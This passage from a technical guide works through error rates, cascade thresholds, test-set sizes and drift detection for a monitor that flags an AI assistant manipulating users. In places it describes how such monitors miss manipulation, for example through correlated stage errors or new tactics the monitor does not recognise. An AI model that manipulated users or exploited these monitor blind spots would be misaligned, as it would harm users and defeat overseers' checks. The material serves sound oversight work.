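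AUC also ignores calibration. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by ten would leave its AUC unchanged, but doctors would then tell a patient with a 40% risk that the risk was 4%. Van Calster and colleagues reject the criticism that AUC misleads when cases are rare, because it was never meant to reflect how serious each kind of error is. They think the mistake is assuming that any particular AUC makes a model useful.

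Two other figures are more informative. Recall at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, measures the share of manipulative dialogues a detector catches when false alarms are capped. Precision at a stated prevalence measures the share of flagged dialogues in the review queue that would be manipulative. Since the prevalence is often uncertain, Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision over a plausible range. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports a ranking measure adjusted to four prevalences, from 1% to 10%, and sets its thresholds without using the test data. Using the test data would let researchers pick the threshold that happened to do best on it. An operator using a cost threshold also needs a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with the share of cases that turned out to be manipulative.

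*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour before it happens. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses no more than 25% of cases and has a precision of at least 70% at a prevalence of 8%. None of the models tested met both conditions. A monitor with 75% recall would need a false-positive rate of 2.8% or lower to pass. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, it would need a rate of about 0.03% or lower, and a tester would need some 9,300 harmless conversations without a single false alarm to be confident that it had achieved this.

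## A worked example: thresholds for a monitor of an AI assistant

Suppose a company wants to know when its AI assistant manipulates users. A false alarm doesn't put a person under suspicion, since the monitor checks the company's own product, but it can still spoil a good reply or lead a reviewer to read a private conversation. People can't read every conversation, so a model that is cheap to run (stage one) scores them all, and a slower, more accurate model (stage two) checks the ones that stage one flags.

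| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 1,000,000 |
| Manipulative conversations a day | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Stage one | 90% recall, 5% false-positive rate |
| Stage two | 90% recall, passes 1% of stage one's false alarms |
| Time to review a conversation | 6 minutes |
| Conversations labelled by people for measurement | 2,000 a week |

A 5% false-positive rate would be too high if stage one blocked replies. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the successor to the company's weapons filters, explains that more false positives are acceptable in a first stage when a flag leads to a closer look instead of a refusal.

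| | Manipulative | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by stage one | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Flagged by both stages | 810 | 500 | 62% |
| Flagged by both, if stage two passes 20% of false alarms | 810 | 9,990 | 7.5% |

*Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for testing computer defences, gives the general formula. If the two stages err independently, the ratios of recall to false-positive rate multiply:

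odds after both stages = starting odds × (recall₁ / false-positive rate₁) × (recall₂ / false-positive rate₂)

Here the likelihood ratios are 18 and 90, which together raise the odds from 1 to 999 to about 1.6 to 1. But recall falls to 81%, because out of 1,000 manipulative cases, stage one misses 100 and stage two misses another 90. To catch 90% overall, each stage would need a recall of about 95%.

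The assumed rates are close to those of one real system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which the first stage escalated about 5.5% and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one escalated exchange in 100 ended in a flag. But the trial concerned requests for weapons, which are probably easier to recognise than manipulation, and it doesn't give recall on live traffic.

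### When both stages make the same mistakes

In the last row of the table, stage two is much worse at dismissing stage one's false alarms, and reading all the alarms would take 1,080 hours a day instead of 131. A surprisingly small overlap between the two stages' errors is enough to cause this. If stage two repeats stage one's verdict on 19% of the false alarms and passes 1% of the rest, it passes about 20% in total. According to *Agentic Security*, two prompts to the same model amount to a single detector that takes longer to run.

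Most of what reaches stage two looks suspicious, so a developer who tests it on ordinary conversations will underestimate its false alarm rate. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a detector of requests for help with cyberattacks. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts, but 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks and 20% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Similarly, the filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set of chemistry questions and 26% of a harder set. The developer should therefore test stage two on a random sample of the conversations that stage one flags.

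Giving the stages different evidence may reduce the overlap. Anthropic's first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations, and its second is a language model that reads the text. Their scores on attempted attacks were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks. That comparison used attacks, so it doesn't directly show that the two stages make different mistakes on harmless conversations. The second stage could also check facts outside the transcript, such as whether an offer really ends today.

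Stage two also needs its own threshold, because 1.8% of the conversations it receives are manipulative, compared with 0.1% of all traffic. If its scores are calibrated on half-and-half data and a miss is again assumed to be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls from 0.95 for all traffic to about 0.53 for stage two, provided the stages err independently. Keeping 0.95 would discard real cases. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), which studies a layered filter for attacks on AI agents, warns that a classifier with a threshold chosen for all traffic can do worse on a concentrated slice than giving every case the same verdict.

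Some designs use stage two only when stage one is unsure. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide prompts with very low or very high scores and sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error than either model alone, though the uncertainty was large. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) sends the cases closest to the median score to stage two. That would work badly for this monitor, because the median conversation is almost certainly harmless, and most high-scoring conversations are false alarms that stage two needs to check.

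### Scoring turns or whole conversations

The 5% rate applies to whole conversations. Suppose stage one scored each turn separately, with an assumed false-positive rate of 0.1%. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of *n* turns is 1 − 0.999^*n*:

| Turns | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 25.9% |

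In practice, false alarms cluster. A user who writes melodramatically may set off the detector repeatedly, so the false alarms fall on fewer conversations. The share of 100-turn conversations with at least one false alarm probably lies between 0.1% and 9.5%.

The company can't solve this by ignoring long conversations. In the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, conversations in one group with severe reality distortion ran to 30 to 50 exchanges or more, and most patterns of reality distortion grew worse as the conversation went on. Scoring each turn also lets the company respond early and gives the detector more chances to catch manipulation, just as it creates more chances for false alarms. A detector that catches only 30% of manipulative turns would catch at least one of five such turns 83% of the time, if its misses are independent.

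The monitor's error rates depend heavily on how it combines the scores. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on short prompts and on long ones averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, compared with 14% in short ones. One that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones, compared with about 1% of harmless short prompts. The probe they selected averaged scores over short windows and used the highest average. It missed 3% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. These prompts were mostly computer code, but a dialogue monitor faces the same tradeoff, because averaging over a whole conversation can hide a brief manipulation and relying on the highest scores can cause false alarms.

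A simple compromise is to raise an alarm only after two flagged turns. If errors are independent, this cuts the false-alarm rate over 100 turns from 9.5% to about 0.5%. The reduction is smaller if the same quirk of style keeps triggering the detector, and the rule misses manipulation confined to one turn.

Some manipulation may be visible only in context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. In difficult tests with long conversations, OpenAI's updates raised the rate of safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The work concerns users in danger, so it is only indirect evidence about manipulation.

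The sensible choice for this monitor is the method of Schirmer and colleagues, which rescores the conversation after each turn and uses a threshold calibrated on whole conversations so that 5% of harmless ones ever cross it.

It should also count errors per user if it keeps records about accounts. After both stages, the false-positive rate is 0.05% per conversation. Someone who has ten harmless conversations a day would have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm in a month, again assuming that errors are independent.

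### Separate thresholds by kind of conversation

Stage one's error rates give the 61% precision already worked out for a prevalence of 8%, but only 8% precision at a prevalence of 0.5%. Those prevalences are assumed, and they are too high for this assistant, whose overall rate is 0.1%. Suppose instead that personal advice makes up 100,000 of its daily conversations and 800 of the 1,000 manipulative ones. The company could then make stage one more sensitive for personal advice and less sensitive elsewhere:

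| Stage one | Personal advice: recall, false-positive rate | Everything else: recall, false-positive rate | Cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operating point | 90%, 5% | 90%, 5% | 900 | 49,950 |
| Two operating points | 95%, 10% | 50%, 0.5% | 860 | 14,419 |

*All operating points are assumed.*

The company loses 40 correct alarms and avoids more than 35,000 false ones. It could lower a threshold elsewhere and still have a shorter queue.

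The objection is that this is unfair to people who ask for personal advice. Their harmless conversations are 20 times as likely to be reviewed as programmers' harmless conversations. They also probably include more people who are lonely or in distress, who are the most likely to mind a stranger reading what they wrote. Programmers could also object, because the monitor misses half of the manipulation in coding conversations.

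Equal error rates wouldn't be fair in every sense either. With prevalences of 8% and 0.5%, they would make an alarm about the high-prevalence group roughly seven times as likely to be correct. To give both groups a precision of 61% at 90% recall, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate in the low-prevalence group from 5% to 0.29%. Because prevalence differs between the groups, the company can't equalise recall, false-positive rates and precision all at once.

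Separate thresholds seem defensible when the extra alarms only trigger another automatic check of the assistant's behaviour, since the extra checks protect the people whose conversations are checked more often. They are harder to defend when an alarm lets a person read the conversation. The company should then require the same probability of manipulation for every kind of conversation, and set thresholds by topic rather than by who the user is. Topic can still be a proxy for a group of people, so the company should also compare false alarms across languages and dialects.

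### A threshold for each action

A monitor can have one score and several thresholds. The cost rule gives the lowest probability that justifies each action:

| Action | One miss is as bad as (assumed) | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Send the conversation to stage two | 200 needless checks | 0.5% |
| Have the assistant redraft its reply | 50 needless redrafts | 2.0% |
| Show the user a note | 20 needless notes | 4.8% |
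| Let a person read the conversation | 5 needless readings | 17% |
| End the conversation | 1 needless ending | 50% |

About 1.8% of stage one's flags are correct, which justifies a second check but not a redraft. If stage two works as assumed, 62% of its flags are correct, enough to justify every action in the table. If it passes 20% of false alarms, 7.5% are correct, which justifies a redraft or a note but not a human reader. These averages can mislead, because a flag that scores just above the alarm threshold is less likely to be correct than one that scores far above it. The company should choose actions by comparing a calibrated score for each conversation with the minimum probability in each row.

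Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by giving a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to the rate of missed attacks and 2 to the false-positive rate on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, these weights treat a single miss as about 100 times as bad as a single false alarm on an ordinary prompt, even though the false-positive rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate. Harmless prompts are so much more common than attacks that a one-percentage-point rise in the false-positive rate adds 9,990 false alarms per million prompts, while the same rise in the miss rate adds ten misses.

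### How large the test set must be

By the rule of three, about 3,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm would support a claim that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%. The predicted rate under this design is 0.05%, but a monitor with that true rate would produce no false alarms in 3,000 conversations only 22% of the time. With 30,000 harmless conversations, the company could make the same claim with up to 20 false alarms, and the same monitor would pass about 92% of the time.

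It is cheaper to label only harmless conversations that stage one has flagged, because stage one flags only about 150 of 3,000 random harmless conversations and the other 2,850 provide no information about stage two. Suppose the company labels 2,000 of these flagged conversations and stage two passes on 20. Stage two's pass rate is then between about 0.6% and 1.5%. The company already knows that stage one flags roughly 5% of harmless conversations, because nearly all its traffic is harmless. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall rate of 0.03% to 0.08%.

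Reviewers have to reread every apparent false alarm in such a sample, since about one flagged conversation in 55 is actually manipulative. A claim about a particular language or topic needs its own sample of the same size. Recall is harder to establish because finding 100 manipulative conversations by random reading would mean labelling about 100,000. If the monitor caught 90 of those 100, its recall would be between about 83% and 94%. The company will therefore need constructed examples, despite their weaknesses.

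### Dividing the labelling budget

The company's 2,000 weekly labels have to measure both false alarms and misses. One possible split is:

| Group | Conversations a day | Manipulative | Labels a week | Manipulative cases expected among the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both stages | 1,310 | 810 | 500 | 309 |
| Dismissed by stage two | 49,540 | 90 | 500 | 0.9 |
| Never flagged | 949,150 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

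The 500 labels on alarms let the company measure precision each week to within about four percentage points. If reviewers already read every alarm, these labels require no extra work, and the company can spend the whole budget on the other groups.

Labelling unflagged conversations helps measure what the monitor misses, which labelling alarms can't do, although a year of these labels would turn up only five or six cases. Neyman allocation, a standard rule for dividing a sample, makes each group's share of the labels proportional to its size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the fraction of the group that is manipulative. For estimating the total amount of manipulation, the rule would put 78% of the labels on conversations that stage one never flagged, 17% on those that stage two dismissed and only 5% on alarms. The split in the table gives alarms a larger share because they also supply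 training examples and an early sign of trouble.

Within the unflagged group, the company can sample conversations with higher scores more often and then reweight the results to correct for this, as Dobi and colleagues do at Pinterest. In their simulation, using a badly outdated risk score left the estimates correct on average but made their range 63% wider.

Labelling conversations with language models would make the budget go further. Pinterest's labelling costs fell more than tenfold when it used them. But only about one unflagged conversation in 9,500 is manipulative, so a model with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false positives for every real case. People would have to check every conversation the model labelled manipulative.

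### Noticing change

The daily counts can reveal some changes without any new labels, and the sampled alarms help to explain them.

| Assumed change | Flagged by stage one | Flagged by both stages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,850 | 1,310 | 62% |
| Manipulation doubles | 51,700 | 2,119 | 76% |
| Stage one's false-positive rate rises to 6% | 60,840 | 1,409 | 57% |
| Manipulation halves | 50,425 | 905 | 45% |
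| Stage one's recall halves | 50,400 | 905 | 45% |

When manipulation doubles, the number of stage-one alarms hardly changes, because most of them are false. The number of final alarms rises by 62%, and precision also rises. If alarms increased while precision fell, that would suggest that harmless conversations had started to look suspicious.

The last two rows are almost identical, so a company that saw its alarms fall by a third couldn't tell from that alone whether the assistant had become safer or had learned to manipulate people in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. In the second case, unflagged manipulative conversations rise from 100 to 550 a day, but labelling 1,000 random conversations a week would still find less than one of them on average. The company could replay a fixed set of known manipulative conversations through the monitor every day. That would catch a fault in the monitor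 but not a new tactic, so the company also needs fresh attempts by testers and a way for users to complain.

Dobi and colleagues compare seven-day averages and alert an engineer when the change exceeds what their sample can reliably detect. For two separate weeks, they give the approximation

smallest detectable relative change ≈ 0.76 × (half-width of the daily 95% range / usual level)

If chance were the only source of variation, this monitor's 1,310 daily alarms would vary by about 71 either way, and it could detect a weekly change of around 4%. Real traffic varies more. At Pinterest, shifts in topic and in how the labeller interprets the policy often cause more daily variation than sampling does. So when an alert goes off, the team relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting the change as real.

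The company should also expect to change the monitor itself. OpenAI warns that its future estimates of distress among users may not be comparable with past ones because its tools keep changing. Pinterest runs the old and new versions of its risk score side by side and checks that their estimates agree. The company in this example could do the same for a week whenever it updates either stage of the monitor. It could also measure precision and missed cases again whenever it updates the assistant.
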